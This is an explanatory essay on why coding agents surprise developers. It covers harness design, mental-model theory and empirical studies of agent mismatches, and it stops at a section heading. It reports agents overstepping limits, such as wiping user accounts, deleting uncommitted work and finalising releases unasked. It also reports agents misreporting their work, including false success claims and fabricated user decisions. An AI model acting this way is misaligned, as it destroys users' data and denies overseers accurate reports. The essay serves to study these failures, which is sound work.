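# Why Coding Agents Do Something Other Than What Their Developers Expect

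## What a coding agent does and what it means for it to surprise its user

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands until it judges the job finished. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the agent in GitHub Copilot are examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language and gets back changed code with a short report. What the agent did often differs from what the developer expected, and this difference is the expectation gap. It can come from a request that leaves details open, from unstated assumptions, or from the model's own judgement about how to do the work.

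Suppose a developer maintains a shop's website, and the page listing all the shop's orders has grown far too long. She asks her agent to "add pagination to the orders page, and keep the change small". Pagination means splitting a long list into pages, so she expects a row of numbered links under the table and changes to one file. The agent instead produces a working page with infinite scroll, which loads more orders as the reader moves down the page. It also edits six files and adds a new library (a package of other people's code, on which the project now depends).

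### The loop

A language model only produces text, so a program around it, which developers call the harness, must open files and run tests. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes three jobs for the harness: assembling what the model reads, declaring which tools the model may use, and running those tools. To run a project's tests, for example, the model writes a line of structured text that names the terminal tool and the command. The harness checks that line, starts the process, captures the output and returns it to the model as text.

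When the developer sends her request about the orders page, the harness first builds a prompt, which is everything the model will read before it responds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what goes into it at OpenAI: a system message from the company's server, definitions of the tools, instructions specific to the model, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder and command shell. Her request comes last. Each item also has a role that marks how much weight it should have, and her request's role, "user", ranks below "system" and "developer". Many teams keep their standing instructions in a rules file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session.

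The model either writes a message to the developer or requests a tool, such as one that lists the files in the folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. The model then uses the result to pick its next action, such as opening the file for the orders page, looking at how other tables on the site work, changing some lines or running the tests. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. That last reply may be a report on finished work or a question.

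The model's own judgement normally ends the run. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops in Claude Code when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. The harness can also end the run. Copilot's harness caps the number of tool calls and checks between passes whether the developer has cancelled.

A turn consists of one message from the developer and all the work the agent does in response. Bolin notes that a single turn could run to hundreds of tool calls. The model chooses these calls, and a record of each choice remains because each new prompt begins with the previous one. A file that the agent happened to open early can therefore stay in the prompt for the rest of the turn.

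A session is a series of turns that share context. If the developer replies that she wanted numbered links, the harness sends the model her new message along with the earlier exchange, including tool calls. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one call. When a session nears that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may disappear at this point. A new session starts without the old conversation, though rules files and any notes the agent has saved load again.

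### What the developer sees of it

Very little of this text reaches her screen. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a simulated Claude Code session in which a developer asks for a fix to a login bug, and labels each item by whether it appears in the terminal, the text window where she works. The page gives sizes in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Anthropic calls the figures illustrative. Added up for the first turn, they come to this:

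| What enters the model's context | Tokens | What the terminal shows |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, saved notes, environment details, tool and skill lists, two rules files | 7,850 | Nothing |
| The developer's request | 45 | All of it |
| Four files, two rules tied to particular folders or file types, a search, the test output | 9,370 | About a line for each |
| The agent's analysis, two edits and closing summary | 2,200 | All of it |
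| Messages from an automatic code formatter | 220 | Nothing |

On these numbers, the developer sees about 11 per cent of the text in full, and her request makes up a small fraction of one per cent. Real sessions will differ because projects' files and rules vary greatly in size, but most of what steers the model is still material she did not type that day.

She can look up some of it. She or her colleagues probably wrote the rules files. Anthropic explains that the /context command in Claude Code lists what is loaded, and Kasper points to a debug view in VS Code that displays the prompts and tool calls. Codex's model-specific instructions are in a public repository, and a user can substitute her own, although OpenAI's server still controls the system message. Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026), an article for companies with software that agents build on,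 therefore overstates the case, at least for Codex, when it describes the system prompt as something its readers can neither see nor change. The model's reasoning is less open, because between steps Codex receives just a summary of it and an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt.

Material that the developer doesn't see can change what the agent produces. For example, Claude Code may add a line to a commit (a saved set of changes) that credits the agent as co-author, and a developer who never asked for this may wonder why. Anthropic says the rule may have come from a reminder that the harness inserted. Microsoft describes a more serious problem. If the model sees no need to look up a library's documentation, it writes code from what it absorbed in training, which may describe an older version. The code then looks fine but fails when someone runs it. Microsoft's article doesn't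 measure how often this happens, but it follows from how the loop works, since the model chooses which tools to call and nothing in the finished code shows that it skipped the lookup.

### Mental models and the two gulfs

The developer's expectation about the orders page came from her mental model of the agent, the working picture she uses to predict what it will do. The standard account of such expectations comes from the psychologist Donald Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, which argues that people form internal models of the things they interact with and use them to predict and explain what those things do.

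Norman thought these pictures were poor engineering but only had to work. They are incomplete, people forget parts of them when they stop using a system, and they mix up features of similar devices. He watched experienced people use pocket calculators and saw them press the clear button several times before starting a problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing. The habit took no real effort, and it meant they didn't have to remember which calculators needed clearing. A developer who ends every request with "keep the change small" may be doing much the same.

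Norman (1986) explains in *Cognitive Engineering* where a user's picture of a system comes from. The user never sees the designer's model, only what Norman calls the system image, which consists of the displays, controls, manual and error messages. Norman's refrigerator had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", which suggested two independent temperatures. He suspected that the machine had only one thermostat and one cooling unit, so that each control affected both compartments. The labels had given him the wrong model, and because the temperature took 24 hours to settle, he had little chance of correcting it by trial.

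A coding agent's system image is mostly the terminal or editor window, and the table above shows roughly how much that leaves out. The system image can also stay the same when the agent changes. Copilot lets developers switch between models from several companies and tries to keep the experience familiar, but according to Kasper the harness gives different models different system prompts and editing tools. A developer who learned the agent's habits under one model gets no sign on the screen that some of them no longer hold. Norman thought good conceptual models were fairly easy to provide for a spreadsheet and "perhaps undoable" for general-purpose systems with a nearly unlimited range of users. Coding agents are among the most general-purpose software, since they accept any sentence about any program.

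Norman describes using a system as crossing two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goal and the actions the system accepts, so she has to turn what she wants into an instruction. The gulf of evaluation lies between the resulting state of the system and her goal, so she has to perceive what happened, interpret it and decide whether it is what she wanted. In his example, someone thinks a printed letter looks wrong. The intention "improve the appearance" becomes "use block paragraphs", then "replace one formatting code with another", and finally keystrokes. The person then prints the letter and checks it against each of those intentions.

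With a coding agent, the developer can stop at the top of that ladder. "Add pagination" is a complete instruction, and the gulf of execution seems almost to close because the model makes the remaining decisions, such as whether to use links or scrolling and whether to use existing code or a new library. The developer finds out about those decisions afterwards, so her work shifts to evaluation, and she has to work out the intentions behind the changes from six edited files. Norman observed that evaluation suffers when results arrive late because people forget the details of what they intended, and in this case she never decided many of those details.

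### Stated, true and inferred requirements

In a footnote, Norman mentions one further model to worry about, the one that "an intelligent program might construct of the person". For a coding agent this is no longer a footnote. The agent acts on some reading of what the developer wants, and to describe how that reading goes astray it helps to keep apart three sets of requirements:

- Stated requirements are what the request says. In the example they are pagination, the orders page and a small change.
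- True requirements are what the task in fact needs, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The difference between these and the stated requirements is the specification gap.
- Inferred requirements are what the agent concludes the task needs, once it has filled in whatever the request left out.

*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper arguing that research on coding agents neglects their users, draws a similar distinction in symbols. A human *H* has an intended specification, *z_H*, and gives the agent *C* an instruction, *q_H*, from which the agent forms its own specification, *z_C*. The paper defines task alignment as the similarity between the two specifications, sim(*z_H*, *z_C*). Human annotators could supply *z_H*, and some measure of textual overlap could compare it with *z_C*.

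Their *z_H* is what the user intends, which is close but not identical to the true requirements, because a developer can be mistaken about what her own task needs. The score also leaves out the instruction itself. If the orders page scored low, the request could have given too little detail for anyone to guess right, or it could have been clear and the agent did something else. The score would be the same in both cases, even though they need very different remedies.

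### Three ways to be surprised

An agent can depart from what the developer said. Suppose she asks for a small change, and the agent edits six files and adds a new dependency. "Small" is a loose word, and six one-line edits might qualify, but adding a dependency as well is hard to defend under any ordinary reading. The request and the finished code are enough to establish this kind of departure.

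It can also depart from what she meant. She meant numbered links, perhaps because her colleagues in the warehouse tell each other to look at page 12. But infinite scroll also breaks a long list into portions, some programmers would accept it as pagination, and nothing in her request rules it out. The requirements the agent inferred match the ones she stated but not her true ones, and nobody could discover this without asking her.

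The agent may also do something the developer had no view on. The library is probably an example, since she was not thinking about dependencies when she typed the request and learned of the new one from the list of changes. It is also the hardest of the three results to classify. If her team has an unwritten habit of avoiding new dependencies, adding the library departs from what she meant, as infinite scroll did. Someone who thinks a new dependency is never a small change would say it goes against what she wrote. Anyone counting how often each kind of mismatch occurs will run into borderline cases like this one, and needs to know what the developer intended and predicted as well as what she wrote.

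An agent can surprise its developer without making an error. Suppose the shop's server sends the complete list of orders every time someone opens the page. Adding numbered links in a single file would hide most of the rows but leave the page as slow as before, so a proper fix has to change the server code too. An agent that found this out and edited two files would surprise the developer, who expected one, but the change would be right. An agent can also make an error that its developer expects, such as leaving outdated comments behind after she has learned that it does this.

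## The kinds of mismatch and how often each is seen

To count mismatches, researchers need a rule for what counts as one and a scheme for sorting borderline cases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides both. It covers 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 repositories (a repository is a project's files together with their history) and identifies 16,118 episodes, called misalignments, in which the agent's work differed from what the developer wanted. What the developer wanted includes what she told the agent to do and what she meant by it, but not her wider interests and values.

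### How an episode enters the count

Most of the sessions come from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text files inside the project. Tang and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for these files and found 14,789 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Most took place in editors such as Cursor, where the agent works in a panel beside the code. The other 5,785 sessions come from a collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). They are command-line sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from developers who agreed to publish their logs.

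An episode counts only if the developer pushed back in the chat. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each whole session, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of a request in turn 3. It then wrote a record of each breakdown, with quotations from the log.

The researchers read 100 of these records and found two recurring faults. The model had flagged agents for behaviour that no developer had complained about, and for things that could not be determined from the log, such as whether an edit had really happened. The researchers then had the model check each record against its quotations, and 16,118 of 29,896 records (54 per cent) passed.

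Two human experts read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93 per cent to be genuine. In classifying a sample of 100 episodes, the model matched the experts' agreed answer 84 per cent of the time on what went wrong, 72 per cent on why, and 64 per cent on how much damage followed. Before discussing their differences, the experts had agreed on the cause in only 65 per cent of cases, so the shares for causes are less reliable than those for symptoms.

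### Seven symptoms

The scheme records what went wrong (the symptom) separately from its cause. About 30 per cent of episodes have more than one symptom, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Symptom | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
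| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

In a constraint violation, the agent breaks a rule or limit that the developer stated. Some rules concern how the agent works. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after approval, and the agents carried on as before, sometimes after several reminders. Other rules concern the code. One developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure.

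Tang and colleagues' example of this symptom is more serious. A developer wanted passwordless login, and the agent changed a cloud service's configuration, which destroyed the existing user accounts. It then prepared another change that would have deleted them again. The example also fits the label poorly. The definition requires an instruction that the developer stated literally, but according to the record, the agent should have inferred this one once the data loss was visible. Few developers think to write "do not delete our users", and some of the 38 per cent may involve unstated assumptions like this one.

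Misread intent covers ambiguous requests that the agent interpreted in a plausible but wrong way. The study's example is an agent building infinite scroll instead of numbered pages.

Inaccurate self-reports are mostly premature claims of success. One developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten items were, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed with a database error about a missing column. More than a quarter of inaccurate self-reports are also constraint violations, because the agent reported that it had met a condition when it had not.

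Faulty implementation is the most ordinary of the seven. The agent attempts the right thing but writes incorrect code. For example, a developer asked for more thorough tests, and the agent wrote one that expected the year 1961 where the program returned 1936. In a wrong diagnosis, the agent misunderstands the project. In one case, a website's build failed with warnings that named particular files. The agent said those files did not exist and blamed outdated settings at the hosting company, but when the developer ran the build again, the same files produced the same errors.

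Overreach often begins with a question. One developer asked "why is slide 2 showing landscape", and the agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. The agent both misread the developer and did too much, as happens in 39 per cent of overreach episodes. Malformed commands are the rarest symptom. In one case the agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command shell, did not accept.

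### Causes

The same episodes serve as examples for most of the causes.

| Cause | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% | The second change that would have deleted the user accounts |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | The false report of ten items out of ten |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | Infinite scroll instead of numbered pages |
| Premature action, before checking the project | 11.11% | The test that expected 1961 |
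| Scope overreach | 9.47% | The change to the slides |
| Context loss | 4.30% | Deleting something the developer had earlier asked the agent to keep |
| Default habit over a stated preference | 2.44% | Adding extra checks to a script that was meant to stay minimal |

Annotators were told to use the top entry when the instruction was clear and no more specific cause fitted, so it shows that the agent disobeyed but not why. Controlled tests are better suited to answering that question. In another 27 per cent of episodes, the annotators could not name a cause. They therefore found no mechanism in the logs for well over half of the episodes.

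Vague requests cause only 15 per cent of all episodes and 44 per cent of those involving misread intent. This is weak evidence that developers write clear requests, because an episode is counted only if the developer complains, and people probably complain more readily when they can point to something they said. The scheme also has no label for unstated assumptions. An episode about the new library on the orders page, for example, could be labelled underspecified instruction, scope overreach or "cannot determine", depending on how the developer worded the complaint.

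### The orders page under this scheme

In one logged case, a developer asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll and called it pagination. The developer's only pushback was to ask, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" In the record, the symptom is misread intent, the cause is an underspecified instruction, the only harm is wasted effort and lost trust, and the resolution is unknown.

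The developer with the shop website would produce the same record if she replied that she wanted numbered links. If she added that she had asked for a small change, an annotator would probably record the six edited files as a second episode, a constraint violation caused by the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction. An annotator who did not count "small" as a limit might call it overreach instead.

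The new library counts as an episode only if the developer types a complaint about it. If she accepts it or removes it by hand, it doesn't count, even though the agent did the same work. The scheme therefore works well for departures from what a developer said and reasonably well for departures from what she meant. It mostly misses things she had no view on, because GPT-5.4 was told to ignore work that an agent took on by itself unless the developer objected.

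### Cost and resolution

Tang and colleagues judged that the developer lost only time and trust in 90.50 per cent of episodes. In 8.44 per cent, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, usually to the code it was working on. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 per cent, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent finalised a release without confirmation, and in another, an agent rewrote the project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

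These shares are approximate because the model got severity right less often than any other label. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, the two models mostly differed on whether a mismatch had only wasted effort or had caused reversible damage. Damage that was hard to reverse stayed below 2 per cent with either model, so it seems to be rare, at least while developers are watching. The researchers warn against crediting the agents for this, since the developers in these sessions were catching mistakes before they spread.

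The logs show how an episode ended in only 1,504 cases (9.33 per cent). Some of the other problems may also have been solved, because people report failures more readily than they confirm fixes. Among the visible resolutions, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49 per cent, the developer took over the work in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself without pushback in 2.99 per cent.

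The 91 per cent figure is not strong evidence that agents rarely catch their own mistakes, because an episode is counted only when the developer objects. If an agent repairs its error before the developer notices, the episode isn't counted, and nobody can tell from these records how often that happens.

### Editors and the command line

Developers ran into about 13 episodes of mismatch per hundred messages they wrote in editors, against 5 on the command line. Constraint violations make up nearly half of command-line episodes and under a third of those in editors, while faulty code is almost three times as common in editors. When command-line agents did damage, it reached systems outside the project in 7.82 per cent of cases, against 1.60 per cent in editors. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference to the wider reach of command-line agents, which deploy websites and call outside services.

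The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, and the command-line sessions are more recent, so the setting may not explain the contrast. When the researchers repeated the comparison within SpecStory alone, the differences remained but were somewhat smaller for the main symptoms. Constraint violations, for instance, accounted for 44.75 per cent of command-line episodes.

The rates per message may also be inaccurate. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark that draws on an early snapshot of SWE-chat, reports that many messages recorded as the user's did not come from a user. Text from agents and tools made up more than half of the opening requests its researchers reviewed. If the 20,574-session study counted some of this text as developer messages, the command-line rate of 5 per hundred is too low.

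### From one session to the next, and over time

Episodes tend to recur within a repository. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had one with probability 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. The same symptoms also recur. When two neighbouring sessions both had episodes, a malformed command was about four times as likely as usual in the second if the first had one, and faulty code was 1.6 times as likely.

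Tang and colleagues conclude that such problems recur until someone fixes their cause. This is convincing for malformed commands, since the agent starts afresh and the developer's command shell has not changed. But the general gap between 0.519 and 0.336 could arise simply because some projects are harder and some developers complain more. Either would produce runs of bad sessions even if nothing carried over from one to the next.

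Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate fell by about 0.8 episodes per hundred developer messages each month, based on the researchers' fitted line. Part of this decline may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, which have a lower rate. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of episodes, while the share involving faulty code, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank. The share of constraint violations also rose within editor sessions and within command-line sessions. The rise in inaccurate self-reports is less certain, because it is too small in each setting alone to rule out chance.

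Broken rules could make up a growing share of mismatches even if agents break fewer rules than they used to, because the total is falling. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of one codebase written entirely by AI, found far fewer corrective messages than Tang's group had found in an earlier study of editor chats, and suggests that agents may have become better at following instructions. One project can't establish that, but it would fit the larger study if agents were improving even faster at writing correct code. Tang and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which they did not test, that it is easier to reward a model in training for passing tests than for keeping to a developer's limits or reporting honestly.

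### Pushback in half of all turns

SWE-chat has grown since the 20,574-session study drew on it. The second release, from September 2026, has almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts from more than 700 repositories. A tool called Entire records the sessions and links them to the resulting commits, so Baumann and colleagues could follow the agent's code as well as the conversation.

In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back after it had finished in another 45.7 per cent. In one case, a user asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory page) and it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. Users also often interrupted just as the agent finished a plan and was about to start on the changes.

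The figure of half of all turns is about ten times the command-line rate of 5 episodes per hundred messages, although both come from similar logs. Much of the difference comes from how the studies count. Baumann and colleagues label every prompt separately, so three complaints about one bug count three times, where Tang and colleagues might record a single episode. Baumann and colleagues' pushback label also includes users who change their own minds ("on second thought, skip the tests"), which is no fault of the agent. The small model that applied the label agreed with human annotators on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 cases out of 100. Its instructions were to lean towards pushback in unclear cases if the prompt contained words such as "wrong" or "broken". The figure of one half is best read as a measure of how much developers steer the agent. The rate of 5 per hundred is closer to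 a count of failures that can be proved from the log, and it will be too low because it leaves out failures that can't be.

Commits included 59.4 per cent of the code that agents produced. The largest share of the rest was code that users chose not to keep. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions and found that 92 never reappeared in any form. These figures are an imperfect measure of mismatch, because a developer may try an idea and drop it, or keep code that doesn't match what they expected. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, the share that was committed rose to 65.0 per cent. Baumann and colleagues note that this could be because the code was closer to what developers wanted or because developers read it less carefully.

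Despite the pushback, 87.5 per cent of sessions scored 50 or more out of 100 for overall success, as rated by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two human annotators reached a similar result on a sample of 100 sessions, placing 88 at 50 or above. But 50 is a low threshold, since the band from 50 to 69 is for sessions that made meaningful progress but left a significant part unfinished or a known defect in place.

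Frequent pushback and decent ratings can go together. The most common type of user in the collection, which the researchers call an expert nitpicker, keeps to one goal and corrects the details until they are right, so a session may consist largely of corrections and still end well.

The ratings are also likely to be too high, because when a developer abandons the agent's work and never commits it, the log isn't collected. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up a tenth of the total and each scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. If they made up a fifth, it would fall to 58.6.

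### Mismatches that leave no trace

If a developer fixes an agent's mistake without telling the agent, researchers can't find it in the chat. People are more likely to speak up when an agent ignores a rule they stated than when it makes a small mistake they can fix in seconds, so constraint violations may rank first partly because they are more annoying. Faulty code should be undercounted most in editors, where fixing it by hand is easiest. It already makes up a larger share of episodes in editors than on the command line, so the true difference could be even larger.

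Overreach that nobody objected to is also missing. Of the 13,778 records that the second pass discarded, 14.97 per cent (about 2,060) described an agent doing something unrequested with no sign that the developer minded. That is more than the roughly 1,640 episodes that Tang and colleagues counted as overreach. Some of those developers must have been pleased with the extra work, and others must not have noticed it.

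Potential failures of this kind are easier to study if researchers don't wait for a complaint. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research lab Transluce had a model compare what agents told their users with evidence in the transcript, such as test output and error messages. Transluce found severe overselling of success, meaning false claims that were flagrant or had serious consequences, in 1.8 per cent of SWE-chat sessions. In one planning session, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to the agent's questions. The agent made up an answer each time, recorded them all as the user's decisions and committed the file. This method can detect false claims that the user believed, but not a developer's private surprise at a change that the agent reported accurately.

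Users of ordinary chatbots often don't react openly to failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the conversations that contained a failure, 79 per cent showed no overt reaction from the user. In 12 per cent the failure was clearly visible, and the rest were mixed. Many of the users who didn't react wrote only one message, so they had no later turn in which to complain. In conversations with several turns, which are a better comparison for coding sessions, the invisible share was 50 per cent. Developers who have to run the code will probably notice more failures than people who only read an answer, but nobody has measured the equivalent share for coding agents.

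Surveys can capture some of what developers don't type. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed, mainly when it departs from the task's intent, scope or direction. These answers depend on memory, though, and developers can't report overreach they didn't notice.

All the session logs come from people who chose to publish them. SWE-chat has 589 users, and about 16 per cent of its sessions come from the repository of Entire, the company behind the recording tool. Liu, Qiu and colleagues' *Agentic Coding in the Wild* covers far more people, with 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions in a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026, but it studies computing load, not mismatches. Neither public collection includes company code in private repositories. Baumann and colleagues think agents might do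 worse there on old, undocumented code, or better on well-organised internal libraries.

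## Predicting what the agent will do

The developer with the shop website makes a prediction before she types her request. She thinks the agent can add pagination in a few minutes by changing one file. If she thought otherwise, she would write the code herself or describe the job differently. Developers rarely type such predictions into a chat, so researchers have to ask for them.

### Where expectations come from

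Software that takes instructions in ordinary language is easy to compare to a person. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which non-experts carried over expectations from human conversation when they wrote prompts. People also tended to decide that a model simply can or can't do something, and their first expectations influenced their later experiences.

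A person who can do a hard task can usually do an easier one of the same kind. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which subjects applied this human pattern of difficulty to a language model, where it doesn't hold. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. One striking success can therefore raise expectations for everything else. A developer who has watched an agent trace a subtle bug through ten files is unlikely to doubt that it can add page links below a table.

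Developers also carry over habits from earlier tools. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) observed engineers who were used to chatbots and treated Claude Code as one. The engineers asked it to make every small change, even adding a comma, and almost entirely ignored the "skills" (ready-made instructions for common jobs) that the researchers had prepared and explained to them.

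A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with automatic marking, and its scores describe a model inside a particular harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit (2026), in *Agent psychometrics*, built a method for predicting whether an agent will succeed at a coding task. They represented the model and the harness separately, and concluded that the environment and the grading setup play a substantial role in measured performance. A model's score may therefore not predict how well it will do when a developer runs it in a different harness on her own code, because both the harness and the tasks have changed.

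### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found a way to measure how people generalise from one answer to the next. Suppose someone sees how a model *f* answers a question *x′*. The human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is the probability she then gives to the model answering a different question, *x*, correctly. Subtracting her earlier belief gives the change that the answer produced:

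Δ(*x* | *x′*, *f*) = *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*)

This matters because people choose what to ask a model. In the researchers' example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier for people. The second model can do more, but a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus may give it all her math problems. If she gives it equal numbers of the three kinds, a third of the answers will be wrong. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

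To study how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues asked people online how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered another question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so later rounds favoured pairs that were more likely to change it. The researchers then trained a small language model on the results to predict when beliefs would change. By its estimates, a wrong answer changes someone's belief with probability 0.46 and a right answer with probability 0.32, so failures should shape expectations more than successes.

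The researchers compared these estimated beliefs with how eight models performed. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When mistakes counted so heavily that a user would need 99 per cent confidence before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues think capable models give people false confidence. The evidence for the high-stakes ranking is thin, since the best model scored only 0.392 and the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs. All eight models are long out of date.

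There seems to be no equivalent measurement for coding agents. Such a measurement would have to define success differently, because an agent can do half a job well or surprise its user with code that works. Experience with a model in a chat window may not help much in predicting what it will do as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), which is about safety testing, argues that researchers have little basis for inferring an agent's behaviour from the same model's answers to questions, partly because a harness gives the model much longer and more complex input.

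### What developers say they expect

Developers write down some of their expectations in rules files, in their own words. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) analysed 91 sets of rules from projects at one large technology company and sorted them into 15 behaviours under four expectations.

| Expectation | Examples of what the rules asked for |
|---|---|
| Adhere to standards and processes | Follow the company's style guides; use the project's own test procedure |
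| Ensure code quality and reliability | Write for the next reader; reuse existing helper functions |
| Solve problems effectively | Read the project first; make the smallest possible change; run the tests; leave unrelated code alone |
| Collaborate with the user | Propose a plan; ask when stuck; keep a file of lessons learned |

Some of these rules can conflict. Developers forbade agents to do anything outside the request, yet some also told them to work out missing details from context. One rule required the agent to offer two to four suggested answers with every question, but to avoid asking if its tools could find the answer. To follow such rules, an agent has to judge which kind of situation it is in, and the developer has to predict that judgement.

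The rules rarely ask for code that works, and Dong and colleagues suggest that developers take working code for granted. A rules file therefore leaves out some of what its writer expects. Expectations also depend on the user's skill. In a separate sample of prompts to a prototyping tool, where some users had little coding experience, people often told the agent to act as an expert designer or programmer and asked it to explain its decisions.

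### The comparison with a junior developer

News stories often compare coding agents to junior developers, so Dong and colleagues asked 15 experienced engineers at the company to compare the two. The engineers held both to similar standards and faulted both for starting work before understanding the wider problem. They saw this as a phase that junior developers grow out of, but as a technical limitation of agents.

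The main difference the engineers saw between junior developers and agents was in how they improve. They expected juniors to ask questions, pick up the team's unwritten habits and learn from code review, but they expected an agent to stay the same unless the user gave it better instructions. One engineer had fixed bugs by hand, and the agent put an old one back the next time he prompted it. Another wanted an agent that could learn from the 1,500 code changes he had reviewed, but his could not.

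A developer who thinks of her agent as a junior colleague is therefore likely to expect a correction to last, although a new session starts without the old conversation. She is also likely to assume that an agent that asks no questions has understood the task, because a sensible junior who didn't know whether the warehouse staff needed page numbers would probably ask. She may also misjudge which tasks are easy for the agent, since the engineers credited agents with broader knowledge than any junior has.

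Treating the agent as a fixed tool can mislead her too, since its habits may change with a new model.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

The best-known measurement of a wrong expectation about AI coding tools is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then simulated a coin flip for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

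For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results come to this:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| The developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without). They knew which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work.

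Experience barely corrected the developers' optimism, perhaps because each task was done only once, so nobody could compare how long it took with AI and without it. Becker and colleagues suspect that this optimism slowed them down. The developers were free to work without AI, but people who think a tool is helping will keep using it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded the changes and wrote the code himself.

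The result applies to experts using tools from early 2025 on large projects they knew well. It also concerns only time. A developer could predict exactly what an agent would write and still underestimate how long it would take to check.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were now an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 new recruits were an estimated 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found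 it hard to report their time.

METR calls the new data an unreliable signal, but the data make it unsafe to assume that developers are still wrong about the direction of the effect. The original forecast of 24 per cent faster falls inside the interval for the returning developers, though not the one for the new recruits.

Surveys can't settle whether AI speeds developers up. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times as much. Value can rise more than speed if people take on different work, and the first trial showed how far off developers' own estimates can be.

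### Expectations before and after at a robotics company

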